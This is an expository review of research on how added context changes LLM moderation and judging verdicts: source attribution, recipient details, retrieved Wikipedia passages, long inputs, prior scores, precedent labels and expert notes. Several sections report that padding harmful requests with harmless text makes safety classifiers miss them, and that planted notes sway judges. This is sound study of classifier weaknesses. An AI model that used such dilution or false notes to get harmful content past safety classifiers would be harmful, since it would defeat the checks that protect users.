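Telling a model who wrote a statement can also change how the model evaluates it. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral Large) write 4,800 short statements on 24 topics, including vaccination mandates, healthcare systems and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0 to 1 ten times, once with no source and once with each of nine sources, such as "a person", "a person from China" or a named AI model. This produced 192,000 ratings. The figures below come from the May 2025 preprint; the final version, *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, appeared in *Science Advances* that November.

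When no source was given, average agreement was generally above 90%, whichever model had written the statement. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement for all four models. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, had the largest overall drop, at 6.2 percentage points. On politics and international relations, its agreement fell by 24.4 points, compared with 14.2 for Grok 2, 4.5 for Mistral (not statistically significant) and 2.6 for o3-mini. Attributing statements to an unspecified AI model changed average agreement by less than one point.

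A minority of scores probably changed far more than the averages suggest. DeepSeek scored one statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 0.85 when it was attributed to "a person" and at 0 when it was attributed to "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 scored a proposal for universal public healthcare at 0.95 from "a person" and at 0 from "a person from the USA", because the proposal didn't fit the American system.

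These examples support Germani and Spitale's view that the cause is not simple hostility to Chinese people. The models seem to have judged whether the statement was what such a person would say, rather than whether it was right. The results on Gaza also fit this view, since DeepSeek and Mistral agreed slightly more with statements on that war when the author was Chinese, and slightly less when the author was American.

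The shift was unwarranted because the instructions asked how far the model agreed with the text. An argument for universal healthcare doesn't get worse because an American makes it. Most of these opinions have no correct rating, but the text was identical each time, so any consistent difference in ratings must come from the source.

According to the University of Zurich, Germani and Spitale warn that this bias could cause serious problems in content moderation. That is plausible, but the models in their study rated how much they agreed with a text and did not apply a rule. A post supporting Taiwan's independence doesn't break an ordinary hate speech rule, whoever wrote it, and a clear rule might keep the model focused on the text. Vague rules, such as a ban on "misleading" political claims, seem riskier because the model has to judge whether a claim is sound. A rule against covert foreign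 influence would make the source relevant, but only as evidence of who was behind a campaign, not as a reason to disagree with the post.

### Age, relationships and account details

Information about the recipient can also matter, since a remark that doesn't bother an adult may hurt a teenager. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!*, collected 5,092 Chinese messages and posts that young people considered toxic but adults did not. The 66 participants, aged 13 to 21, also recorded who had sent each message and rated its risk as low, medium or high. "Low" meant that it might cause discomfort but was unlikely to cause harm.

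The researchers tested five models with three prompts. The first gave only the text and the task. The second added that the recipient was aged 13 to 21. The third gave the recipient's exact age and gender and the sender's relationship to the recipient. It also included a statement that these details and certain features of the text affect young people's judgements.

The third prompt made every model more accurate at judging whether a text was toxic to the young person. The gain ranged from 0.9 percentage points for GLM-4 to 11.8 for Qwen2.5, and GPT-4o went from 61.0% to 67.7%. But when the models rated how risky a toxic text was, the added details often made them too severe. The table gives the share of low-risk texts that each model correctly rated as low.

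| Model | Text only | Age range added | Full details added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 85% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 72% | 64% | 52% |
| GLM-4 (9B) | 32% | 30% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 26% | 32% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 6% | 6% | 2% |

Li and colleagues report that GLM-4 rated 1,170 low-risk texts too high with the first prompt and 1,275 with the third. GPT-4o, the only large general model in the test, was the exception. Qwen2.5 rated texts more severely when given full details. It then caught 89% of the high-risk texts, up from 47%, but fewer than one in ten of its "high" ratings were correct. A service for children might accept some false alarms to catch more serious cases, but human reviewers couldn't use such ratings to decide what to read first.

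Some change was warranted because the question was about a particular young person. The participants were less likely to find a remark toxic if it came from a friend or partner than if it came from a stranger. When they did find a family member's remark toxic, they tended to rate it as riskier. The sender's identity should therefore lower some verdicts and raise others. In their published example prompt, Li and colleagues say that age, gender and the sender matter, but not in which direction. The smaller models may have become more cautious in general because the prompt mentioned a young recipient.

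The "correct" rating is also often the view of one teenager, because adults had judged all these texts harmless and the participants labelled different sets of texts. A model's verdict can differ from that rating and might still match another teenager's.

Account details are less clearly useful than the conversation itself. In *Context Matters*, Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues (2025) trained several classifiers to recognise abusive replies, using about 153,000 replies from Twitter. Including the tweet being answered improved the results substantially, while including account details helped little. However, most of the labels came from Perspective API, which scores text without seeing the account, so the classifiers had little to gain from knowing who was involved. The study gives good reason to show a moderator model the preceding post, but it doesn't settle whether account details would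 help under a rule that makes them relevant, such as one against repeatedly harassing the same person.

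## Notes and documents that have no bearing on the case

A moderation prompt can include text that has nothing to do with the decision, such as an encyclopedia page added by search software. Such text is a placebo note, so the verdict should be the same with or without it. In several experiments verdicts changed anyway, and the direction of the change depended on the kind of text.

### Harmless passages beside harmful requests

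Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds passages related to the user's request and adds them to the prompt. A safety classifier that checks this prompt receives the request and the passages together.

She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, measured how added passages change moderation verdicts. They collected 6,795 harmful requests from seven public test sets and used a keyword search to add five passages from English Wikipedia to each. Five classifiers judged every request with and without the passages. Three were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, which Meta trained for safety decisions. The other two were GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, general-purpose open models from OpenAI that the researchers prompted for the same task. The correct verdict was always "unsafe", because a harmless encyclopedia passage doesn't make a request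 less harmful.

On average, 10.9% of verdicts flipped, with a range of 3% to 24% across the classifiers, and the miss rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. Since every request was harmful, these figures imply that about 9.1% of requests went from caught to missed (a negative flip) and 1.8% went from missed to caught, so about five in six flips were negative. The average negative share per classifier was lower, at 72%, because it gives each classifier equal weight, and Llama Guard 4, which flipped most often, also had the highest negative share, at about 90%.

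The classifiers also judged 54,179 chatbot replies, which eight models wrote in answer to the requests, using the passages. They judged each reply twice, once beside the bare request and once beside the request with its passages. On average, 8.4% of verdicts flipped. GPT-oss-20B, the second steadiest classifier on requests, flipped most often on replies, at about 15%.

The replies had no labels, so She and colleagues checked 150 flips by hand and judged 64% of them negative. They conclude that the passages often make classifiers miss harmful replies they had caught before. But when 50 flips from replies to harmless requests were added to the sample, 46.5% of the 200 went from "safe" to "unsafe". Two-thirds of the 30 Llama Guard 3 flips in the original sample were improvements.

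The researchers also tested the passages on 1,569 harmless requests that sound dangerous. About 14% of verdicts flipped, but only a third of those flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. The passages seem to have made the classifiers more lenient in general, which makes them more accurate on harmless requests and less accurate on harmful ones.

If both results carried over to a service where 900 of every 1,000 requests are harmless, the service would have roughly 40 fewer false alarms and 7 more misses per 1,000 requests. Its accuracy would improve even though it caught less harmful content. The actual drop in false alarms would probably be smaller, because few ordinary requests sound dangerous.

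### Why one passage was nearly enough

She and her colleagues varied the number of passages from one to ten, and a single passage caused most of the flips. For replies, GPT-oss-20B's flip rate was 12.4% with one passage and 15.5% with eight. The other classifiers' rates rose by only 0.7 to 1.5 points as passages were added. For requests, only Llama Guard 4 was clearly sensitive to the number of passages.

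The flip rate understates the harm from extra passages, though, because it counts negative and positive flips alike. With one passage, 55% of Llama Guard 4's flips on requests were negative, and with ten passages 95% were. For Llama Guard 3, the share rose from 50% to 75%. The miss rate barely changes when flips split evenly, so for these two classifiers the first passage mainly changed which requests they missed, and later passages caused most of the rise in the miss rate.

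The relevance of the added passages mattered less than one might expect. Replacing related passages with random ones made flips on requests rarer for three classifiers and more common for the other two. On replies, the flip rate fell by 1.4 to 2.6 points for four of the five. A different search method also lowered most flip rates, but many flips remained.

The first passage may have a large effect because it dilutes the request. Each passage had at least 1,000 characters, or perhaps 170 words. Adding one to a 15-word request cuts the request's share of the text from 100% to about 8%, while adding nine more cuts it by only about 7 more percentage points, to about 1%.

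Another possible cause is the wording around the passages. The RAG prompt includes an instruction for the chatbot to answer the question using its own knowledge and the documents. This instruction is added with the first passage and doesn't change when more passages are added. The researchers didn't test the instruction without any passages, so it could be responsible for some of the flips. They also suggest two explanations that they didn't test. Classifiers may associate informational text with safe content, or they may default to "safe" when the input gets complicated.

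### More reasoning and an instruction to ignore the passages

The GPT-oss models have a setting for how much they reason before answering, and the main experiment used the low setting. On the high setting, GPT-oss-20B hit its length limit before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases, so She and colleagues report results only for GPT-oss-120B. Its flip rate fell by about 0.5 points on requests and 1.5 points on replies. Negative flips made up a smaller share of its flips on requests but were still the majority, so it missed more harmful requests with the passages than without them.

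The other fix was to tell the classifier in its prompt that the user's message might contain retrieved passages and that it should ignore them. Flip rates fell for three of the five classifiers on requests and for all five on replies. But on requests, the negative share of flips rose for four of the five. A higher share doesn't necessarily mean more misses. For example, if the flip rate falls from 10% to 8% while the negative share rises from 70% to 80%, negative flips fall from 7% of requests to 6.4%. Still, the improvement is small for an instruction that describes the problem exactly.

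Telling a model to ignore a picture has had similarly limited success. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to choose one of four labels for how literally a sentence uses a phrase such as "kicked the bucket", and told them to ignore any image. Seven models met the researchers' standard for replacing a human annotator in at least one setup, yet adding an image changed about 15% of their labels. For GPT-5.2, it changed 9–10%. Average agreement with human annotators across all 13 models still stayed between 53.7% and 54.7%, because the gains and losses in agreement cancelled out.

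The labels didn't follow the meaning of the images either. When a model gave different labels beside a literal and a figurative image, only 37% of the differences were in the direction of the meaning shown, so the images seem to have affected the labels mostly for other reasons. This wasn't a moderation task, and its four labels leave more room for small changes than "violates" and "does not violate" do. Among the seven better models, 71% of the label differences didn't change the answer from literal to figurative or the reverse.

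### A line naming the topic and the speaker

Even one line can change a verdict. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) prompted models to describe who might have written harmless comments, and in what situation. The scenes involved politics, debates and conspiracy theories more often for comments the models had wrongly flagged than for those they had correctly passed.

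To test whether such associations affect verdicts, the researchers put an opening line before each of 5,000 harmless comments from news sites. One version read "In a discussion about politics, a politician commented:", and the neutral version replaced the topic with "something" and the speaker with "someone". The models rated how toxic each comment was, and a high enough rating counted as a false alarm. The table gives the false alarm rates and their change from the neutral line in percentage points.

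| Topic and speaker | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something, someone | 0.60% | 0.98% | 5.56% |
| Politics, a politician | 0.86% (+0.26) | 1.88% (+0.90) | 6.16% (+0.60) |
| Workplace, a colleague | 0.74% (+0.14) | 1.34% (+0.36) | 5.02% (−0.54) |
| Politics, a Democrat | 0.60% (0.00) | 1.36% (+0.38) | 5.74% (+0.18) |
| Politics, a Republican | 0.76% (+0.16) | 2.14% (+1.16) | 6.62% (+1.06) |

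The Republican line raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's false alarms from 49 comments to 107. GPT-4 Turbo's largest increase was from 30 to 43. The workplace line made Llama slightly more lenient.

Wang and colleagues treat this as a test of topics, but each line also names a speaker. Three of the lines are about politics, yet GPT-4 Turbo's false alarm rate rose when the speaker was a politician or a Republican and not when the speaker was a Democrat, so topic alone can't explain the result. The Democrat and Republican lines differ only in the speaker's party, and all three models flagged more comments with the Republican line.

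Some of the extra flags may be defensible. Annotators labelled the comments without these lines, and "You people never learn" could sound more hostile from a politician than from an unnamed person. Judging the same words differently depending on the politician's party is much harder to justify.

These are net changes, so they also leave out flips in opposite directions that cancel out. The researchers don't report flip rates, but their standard errors allow a rough estimate. In a paired test with a small net change, the share of verdicts that flipped is about N × SE², where N is the number of comments and SE is the standard error of the change. For Llama with the Democrat line, that gives 5,000 × 0.0028² ≈ 0.039, or nearly 200 flips, although false alarms rose by only nine. Some of these flips may be run-to-run noise.

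### Harmful sentences in long inputs

A moderator model may also have to find one harmful remark in a long thread or document. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed harmful requests and replies in harmless Wikipedia text and increased the total length from 256 words to about 32,800. They tested 13 safety classifiers, two of them at both a strict and a loose setting. On average, the share of harmful items caught fell from 76% to 25%.

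To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, the researchers filled the same space with copies of the harmful text. Detection then fell only from 85% to 68%, so dilution caused most of the original loss. In six classifiers, the harmful text's share of attention fell by a factor of three to five as the harmless text grew. When the researchers hid the harmless text from these classifiers in long inputs, detection rose from 48% to 70%.

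The losses can start at modest lengths. Llama Guard 4 caught 56% of harmful items at 256 words and 25% at 1,000 words, about the length of five passages in the RAG experiment. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a safety model built on GPT-oss-20B, fell only from 84% to 82%. This matches the RAG results for requests, where Llama Guard 4 was the least steady and the GPT-oss models did better. The similarity makes dilution a more plausible explanation for the flipped verdicts in that experiment.

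Chen and colleagues found that classifiers caught harmful text more often at the start or end of the input than in the middle. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters numbered lists of sentences and asked which were harmful. The models generally did best when the harmful sentences were near the start, and found explicit abuse more easily than implied abuse. They found fewer of the harmful sentences as the researchers added harmless ones.

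When given lists of sentences, the models often estimated the number of harmful ones fairly well but picked the wrong ones. When they judged sentences one at a time, they flagged far too many. Llama-3-8B, for example, called 71% of one dataset hateful, while the annotators called 38% hateful. Surrounding text can correct a model's tendency to flag too much while making it worse at finding the real violations. The lists were assembled at random, so results on real conversations could differ.

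One remedy is to split a long text into blocks, check each separately and flag the whole text if any block is flagged. Using blocks of up to 512 words raised the average F1 of six classifiers on the longest texts from 0.40 to between 0.76 and 0.78. It didn't help with texts of 256 words, and it takes more computation.

Each extra block also adds a chance of a false alarm. The main test probably understates this problem, because the researchers had already discarded any Wikipedia text that any of several safety classifiers flagged. Splitting can also separate a quoted slur from the sentence condemning it.

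### Why shuffled explanations seemed harmless

These results seem to conflict with the finding of Alloula and colleagues that explanations of the wrong slang term barely changed average F1. The experiments differed in several ways at once:

| | Wikipedia passages | Shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Added text | Encyclopedia passages in the user's message | An explanation of a term from another request |
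| Length | At least 1,000 characters per passage, usually five passages | Short |
| Models | Three safety classifiers and two general open models | Ten general models and three safety classifiers |
| Content | Harmful requests in the main test | Harmful and harmless requests |
| Main measure | Flip rate | Average F1 |

The measure could explain much of the conflict. Suppose a model judges the 194 slang requests, 61 of which violate the rule, and makes 40 correct flags and 30 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.61. A shuffled explanation then makes it more lenient, and it drops 4 of the correct flags and 10 of the false alarms. That changes 14 verdicts, or 7%, but F1 only rises to 0.62. In a test with only harmful requests, every verdict that changed to "safe" would be an extra miss.

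Individual verdicts flipped in the shuffled test, so Alloula and colleagues' conclusion that models are robust to irrelevant notes is fair only for average performance.

Length probably matters too, since a short definition dilutes a request much less than five encyclopedia passages do. The choice of model may also matter. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports how models judged personal disputes from Reddit with and without irrelevant text. Neutral text raised the average probability that Qwen3-4B assigned to "not at fault" from 47% to 73%, while GPT-4.1's stayed at 87%. But capable models can be affected too, since GPT-5.2 changed labels in the image test.

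None of these studies tested the same models on the same requests, once with a shuffled definition and once with an encyclopedia passage, so it is still unclear how much of the difference comes from length, the kind of text or its place in the prompt. Dilution has the best support, but only from tests on long inputs. The idea that informational text makes a request look safe is still a guess. A simple check would be to replace the encyclopedia passages with equally long, harmless fiction or casual chat and see whether the classifiers become just as lenient.

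## Notes that carry an earlier verdict

Most notes give the moderator model evidence about a comment, but an earlier verdict also gives it an answer. A second reviewer who copies that answer will be right whenever the first reviewer was, but will also repeat the first reviewer's mistakes, which a second review is meant to catch.

*Anchoring* is the pull of a judgement toward a score or label seen beforehand. In one experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 typically guessed 25%, and those who saw it stop at 65 typically guessed 45%. Unlike the number on the wheel, a real reviewer's verdict is relevant to the comment being judged, so some pull is warranted.

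Earlier verdicts can end up in a moderation prompt in several ways. On appeal, the software may send the original decision along with the post. In a multi-stage filter, a cheap classifier screens every post and sends the doubtful ones, with the labels it gave them, to a stronger model. A search tool may add similar past cases and their decisions. If a service runs many comments through one conversation to save money, the prompt for each comment includes all the earlier answers.

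### Earlier scores on the same text

The largest test of anchoring in models that grade text comes from Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. Eight models graded 20 texts from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as acceptance. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, which GPT-5.2 had written to be competent but not exceptional. Each text came with one of three prompts:

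- the task, the text and the grading criteria
- the same, plus a statement that the text was a revision
- the same, plus a statement that the text was a revision, an attempt number and a "prior score"

The software drew the prior score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it always implied an earlier rejection. The researchers made 192,000 calls in all. The table compares the third prompt with the first.

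| Model | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The fall in score was statistically reliable for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, but the two increases in acceptance could be due to chance. Model size was a poor predictor of how much the results changed, since the smallest Llama model changed most and the middle-sized one least.

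As with the coin-toss labels described earlier, the models had no evidence that the score was random, so these shifts weren't necessarily mistakes. But the prompt attributed the score to an earlier attempt. A writer has presumably improved the text since then, so the old score should count for less. Every earlier score was below the threshold, so the experiment can't show whether a high one would raise grades by as much.

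On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 began its score with the digit 5 about 93% of the time when the prompt had no history, and with the digit 4 practically every time when it had one, whatever the prior score was. If the model were anchoring as people do, a prior score of 1 should have lowered the new score more than a prior score of 3.9, so the model seems to have responded more to the history of rejection than to the number. The attempt number may also have contributed, as Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge, because it appeared only in the third prompt. On a summarisation task, however, each extra point in the prior score raised the new score by about 0.27.

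### Wrong labels in a compliance system

Kapetanovic and colleagues at the communications company Infobip ran a second experiment that is closer to moderation. They used 441 messages from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. Humans had labelled each one "compliant", "drifting" or "shaft", the system's name for prohibited content. An older classifier built on Llama-3-8B had labelled 219 of the messages correctly and 222 incorrectly. GPT-4.1 then judged the same messages.

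The researchers ran GPT-4.1 on the classifier's 222 errors, with and without the classifier's wrong label in the prompt. It corrected 21.62% without the label and 11.26% with it, so including the label cut corrections by nearly half. For the other 219 messages, they added a false label to the prompt, chosen at random from the two wrong ones. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these messages correctly without a label, and it switched 17 of them (10.18%) to the false label.

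GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong answer on 66% of the classifier's errors even when it didn't see the classifier's label. Either the two models share blind spots or some of the human labels are debatable. Either way, a second model is a weaker check on the first than a platform might assume.

The experiment never showed GPT-4.1 a correct label, so it didn't test what would happen if the software passed on the classifier's real output. GPT-4.1 would then correct 23 fewer of the classifier's errors. But on its own, GPT-4.1 got 52 of the 219 messages that the classifier labeled correctly wrong, and seeing the correct labels might have prevented many of those mistakes. Across all the messages, the two systems were about equally accurate (48.8% for GPT-4.1 and 49.7% for the classifier), so the label could have been worth showing.

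### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

The researchers also tried two common remedies on GPT-4.1. One was a warning to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision details. The other was an instruction to analyse each criterion separately before deciding. The published percentages for the compliance messages correspond to these numbers of correct verdicts:

| Prompt | Classifier's 222 errors, no label shown | Same, wrong label shown | Classifier's 219 correct cases, no label shown | Same, false label shown |
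|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48 | 25 | 167 | 150 |
| Step by step | 82 | 50 | 149 | 137 |
| Warning | 66 | 50 | 163 | 163 |

With the warning, the random false labels caused no net loss of accuracy. The warning worked less well against the classifier's real mistakes, which still led to 16 fewer corrections. Those mistakes were presumably more plausible than the random labels, and they are the kind a real pipeline would pass on.

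With a prompt to reason step by step, GPT-4.1 corrected more of the classifier's errors but misjudged more of the other messages. The prompt didn't clearly make GPT-4.1 less likely to adopt a false label. Of the 149 messages it judged correctly with this prompt and no label, it switched its verdict on 20 to match a false label when one was added.

Neither the warning nor step-by-step reasoning worked for numerical scores. On one summarisation text, the rejection history lowered GPT-4.1's score by 0.43 with the standard prompt, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning. The warning did stop the new score from varying with the size of the old one, so a team that compared only high and low prior scores would wrongly conclude that the warning worked.

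Kapetanovic and colleagues tested one model, one text and one set of messages. This is a narrow basis for choosing a remedy, and they recommend neither remedy for general use. They advise leaving irrelevant history out of the prompt where the workflow allows it.

### The model's own earlier answers

When the same model handles both the first review and the appeal, it matters whether the prompt presents the first decision as the model's own. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied this with geography questions in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, chose between two latitudes for a city. It then received advice from a fictional second model, whose accuracy was stated, and could change its answer.

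Gemma changed its first answer 32.5% of the time when the prompt hid that answer and 13.1% of the time when the prompt showed it. When the prompt attributed the answer to another model, Gemma changed it about a third of the time whether or not it was visible.

Gemma gave too much weight to the adviser's disagreement. Its confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes after opposing advice, but only 1.1 times as far after supporting advice. Some prompts listed the adviser's accuracy as 50%, with an explanation that this was random chance. Such advice is a placebo note and should change nothing. Yet when its first choice was hidden, Gemma switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above roughly 77%. Some switching happens by chance, but this is stronger evidence of overweighting than the random scores, because Gemma was told that the advice was worthless.

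Kumaran and colleagues found both tendencies in GPT-4o too. If they carry over to moderation, an appeal could go wrong in two ways, depending on how the software presents the first verdict. A model shown the verdict as its own earlier answer may keep it too often, while a model told that "a previous reviewer marked this comment as violating" may give that verdict too much weight.

Long conversations raise a related problem, since a model can see its earlier verdicts on other comments. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) gave 12 models items to judge either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. For forum comments, the model's usual answer to "Is this comment appropriate?" changed in about 11% of comparisons. The average shift was only about three percentage points, and the margin of error around it just extended to zero. Across all subject areas, the shift was larger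 for items on which a model's answers already varied between runs.

The direction of the shift is doubtful. Temkit describes a drift toward "no", strongest after a history of mostly "no" answers. But under the paper's formula, the reported scores mean that "yes" became more likely after every kind of history, and direct measurements of probability in two small models gave the same result. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that a run of removals leads to more removals, though it is still a good reason to give each comment a fresh conversation, as the paper recommends.

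### Past cases and their recorded decisions

Both the facts of a past case and its recorded decision could influence a model that is shown the case as precedent. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed each separately in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. Their November study covers refunds, warranties and insurance claims, not content moderation, but the task has the same form, with a written policy, a new case and three past cases. It used recent models, mainly DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

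In one example, a customer wants a refund for a co-operative game after an update removed the online mode that the shop had advertised. The customer bought it 9 days ago and has played for 3 hours. The policy, paraphrased from that of the game shop Steam, guarantees refunds within 14 days and under 2 hours of play, and leaves other requests to discretion. The three past cases are near-copies of this request, each with a change that should rule out a refund. One customer had bought in-game currency, another was banned in that game, and the third had owned the game for 200 days and played for 120 hours.

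With no past cases, DeepSeek approved the request in one of six runs. With the three past cases recorded as denials, it never approved the request. When the researchers changed only those three decisions to approvals, it approved the request in all six runs.

DeepSeek's answer was reasonable given what the prompt contained. If a shop had refunded someone after 120 hours of play, that would be a strong argument for refunding someone after three hours. But the records may be wrong, and the model has no independent way to check them.

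The main experiment used 65 borderline requests under nine public policies. A request counted as borderline if DeepSeek, deciding without precedents, approved it in some runs and denied it in others. Each request had two sets of near-copies, one with facts that justified approval and one with facts that justified denial. The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the new request.

| Recorded decision on the past cases | Facts that justify approval | Facts that justify denial |
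|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Denied | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decisions from denied to approved raised the approval rate by an average of 41.7 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Luna showed a similar effect of 32.7 points. On a separate set of invented policies, Claude Haiku 5.5 showed an effect of 30.9 points.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When no decisions were shown, DeepSeek approved the new request 26.2 points less often after past cases that deserved approval than after ones that deserved denial. One possible reason is that a request with three hours of play looks weak beside three requests that were all under the two-hour limit. If moderator models behave the same way, a borderline insult would look worse beside three friendly jokes than beside three vicious attacks.

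Testing the facts and decisions of past cases together would hide most of their separate effects. With the correct decision attached to every past case, DeepSeek approved 44.1% of the time when shown past cases that deserved approval and 28.7% when shown ones that deserved denial. A team that ran only this test would see a modest 15-point shift toward the precedents and miss two much larger effects that partly cancel out. It might also miss that both rates are below DeepSeek's 55.1% approval rate without precedents. Removing the decisions from past cases doesn't make them neutral either, because the facts still have an effect.

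The facts could usefully correct DeepSeek's verdicts if the comparison revealed real weaknesses in the new request. To check, Yao and colleagues had three people judge 40 of the requests using only the policy. The facts shifted DeepSeek's verdicts about as much for requests the people would approve (24.6 points) as for those they would deny (23.3 points), so they often led DeepSeek away from the human answer. But with only 40 requests, the margin of error on the difference is about 25 points either way.

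On the invented policies, reasoning before answering cut the effect of the recorded decisions from 55.1 to 37.5 points. It also made DeepSeek much stricter in general, which may account for part of the drop.

### Near-copies and other past cases

Recorded decisions had much less influence when the past cases were less similar to the request. In another run, DeepSeek was given past cases that were near-copies of either the request or a different request under the same policy. Changing the recorded decisions moved the approval rate by 42.7 points with near-copies of the request and by 9.0 points with near-copies of the different one. The effect of the facts fell only from 29.0 to 22.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

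It makes sense for a model to follow an earlier verdict more closely when it concerns a near-copy, since similar posts should get similar verdicts. But this also makes a wrong verdict more harmful, because users often repost the same joke or insult with a few words changed, and a search tool will fetch the wrong verdict for each new version. A wrong verdict on a loosely related post would do less damage, though the facts in its record could still distort the comparison.

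The influence also depends on how clear-cut the new request is. Yao and colleagues found that recorded decisions had no measurable effect on 44 requests that DeepSeek always denied without them. However, the recorded decisions in this test were about other requests, and such precedents have only a weak effect even on borderline cases.

### Re-deciding stored labels

One way to deal with wrong records is to have a model decide each retrieved case again from its facts alone, and show the new decision instead of the stored one. Yao and colleagues tested this on a collection of past cases after reversing 25% of the decisions. They tried four versions, using either DeepSeek or Claude Haiku to separately check either every case or only the doubtful ones.

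The planned measure was how far the new decisions moved toward any wrong labels in the prompt, and the goal was to cut this by at least 70%. The four versions cut it by an estimated 31–50%, and none of the reductions was statistically distinguishable from zero. The measure counts the checker's own mistakes, which occur even when every stored decision is right, as well as the reversed records.

In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers measured only the damage from the reversed records. Without a checker, these records moved decisions by 18.3 points when the reversals were random and by 40.2 points when they affected the cases the search tool ranked highest. With a checker, the figures ranged from −2.0 to 9.8 points. Re-deciding therefore seems to remove most of the harm from bad records, but it adds some errors of its own. DeepSeek had also confirmed many of the original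 labels, which may have made it look more reliable as a checker than it would be elsewhere.

Leaving out the recorded decisions did about as well as re-deciding when the reversals were random (2.9 points) and worse when they affected the top-ranked cases (16.7 points). It needs no extra model calls.

### Judges that gather their own evidence

A moderator model might be safer if it can open links, search for slang or read the rest of a thread, because it can check an earlier verdict against the evidence. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Grounded but Not Immune*, using models that judge whether AI agents completed tasks such as fixing software or reorganising files. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect the finished work. The researchers looked for *confirmation bias*, the tendency to search for or interpret evidence in favour of a conclusion already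 suggested.

Each judge first decided a case without a note. It then judged the same case again with a note that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict. The note was therefore false whenever the judge had been right and true whenever the judge had been wrong. These are the totals across five datasets:

| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy without and with the note |
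|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 76.3% → 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 74.7% → 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 72.1% → 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 70.5% → 62.8% |

Opus was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate with it. Sonnet was relatively steady, but this may be partly due to how the test was set up, because Sonnet had produced the work in the two datasets that supplied most of its cases.

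Every judge changed its verdict more often when the note was true than when it was false. The evidence may have partly protected against false notes, or the judges may have been less confident in the cases they had got wrong.

A panel of three models compared the judges' records to classify what went wrong. The two Claude models' most common failure was to find the right evidence but still side with the expert, which accounted for 75% of Opus's overturned verdicts and 67% of Sonnet's. In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and then failed the agent, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." The two open models more often invented a fault or stopped looking too soon.

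The wording of the note strongly affected the results. In a separate test, Sonnet marked which of several types of error appeared in failed work. It marked 65% of the types it had previously left unmarked when a note stated that those errors were present, and 22% when the note said that an expert had flagged them and that they should be verified. Claims from a "domain expert" had about twice the effect of claims from an earlier LLM judge. Even a casual remark from someone who said they had "only skimmed" the work overturned an average of 11% of correct verdicts.

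### When an earlier verdict helps

Earlier verdicts are often right, so a model that ignored them would lose good evidence. Some of the results support this. In moderation tests by Mazzoni and Failla, past cases with their decisions generally helped Jev pick the right policy, but for Laya they often changed only how much it flagged. Yao and colleagues gave DeepSeek 24 simple cases that depended on one step of arithmetic, such as counting days against a deadline. Its accuracy was 79.9% without precedents, 93.8% with correctly labelled precedents and 81.2% with wrongly labelled ones. Wrong labels did no visible harm in this test, but 24 cases are too few to establish the size of the benefit from correct ones.

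Brown and colleagues found that in about a third of the corrections in their study, the note prompted the judge to make a decisive check it had skipped. Other corrections came from rereading the same evidence or from deferring to a note that happened to be right.

In their test of remedies on Sonnet, with somewhat different starting rates from those in the table, the note overturned 18% of correct verdicts and corrected 30% of wrong ones. When an added line told the judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion, the rates fell to 5% and 12%. The instruction therefore prevented most of the mistaken reversals, but also most of the corrections.

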